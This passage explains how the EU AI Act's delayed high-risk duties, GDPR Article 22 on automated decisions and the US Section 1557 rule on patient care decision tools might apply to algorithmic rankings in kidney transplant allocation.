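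The high-risk duties do not yet apply because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they begin on December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028, for regulated products such as medical devices. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards; only one had appeared by October. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* adds that medical devices will remain subject to both the AI Act and device law, though the Commission may remove duplicate requirements. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, high-risk systems for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any event.

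### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already applies, whether or not the software counts as AI. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. National law can authorize such decisions with suitable safeguards, and the conditions are stricter for decisions that use health data.

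A doctor considers every offer, so the decision is not fully automated for a patient who receives one. An allocation body could cite this to argue that no decision is fully automated. But if Walter were 60th on a European list and the third patient accepted the kidney, no doctor would have considered it for him, and the computer's ranking would have determined that he was not offered it.

In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A patient could argue that the same reasoning applies to a transplant ranking. That argument might still fail where national transplant law authorizes the ranking, and no court appears to have ruled on it in an organ allocation case. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to reword Article 22 adds to the uncertainty.

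### The US rule on patient care decision tools

The main US rule in this area is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation extends this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include software and even paper flowcharts. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these traits as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

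A transplant program that used a race-adjusted eGFR to decide on a referral would plainly have to examine that measure. EPTS uses the patient's age, so a program that relied on it when advising patients should examine that score too. The regulation does not ban every use of a listed trait or define exactly what counts as a reasonable effort.

The duty to search for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs. A model that never receives a patient's race can still be less accurate for Black patients. The general ban on discrimination would then apply, but the duty to search for the problem would not.

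It is also unclear whether the regulation applies to the match run. It covers hospitals when they use a tool to support clinical decisions, but the OPTN produces the ranking under federal contracts and HRSA's oversight. A patient who thought the ranking discriminated by age might have to challenge the policy or the agency behind it, since a hospital's duty to check its own tools might not help.
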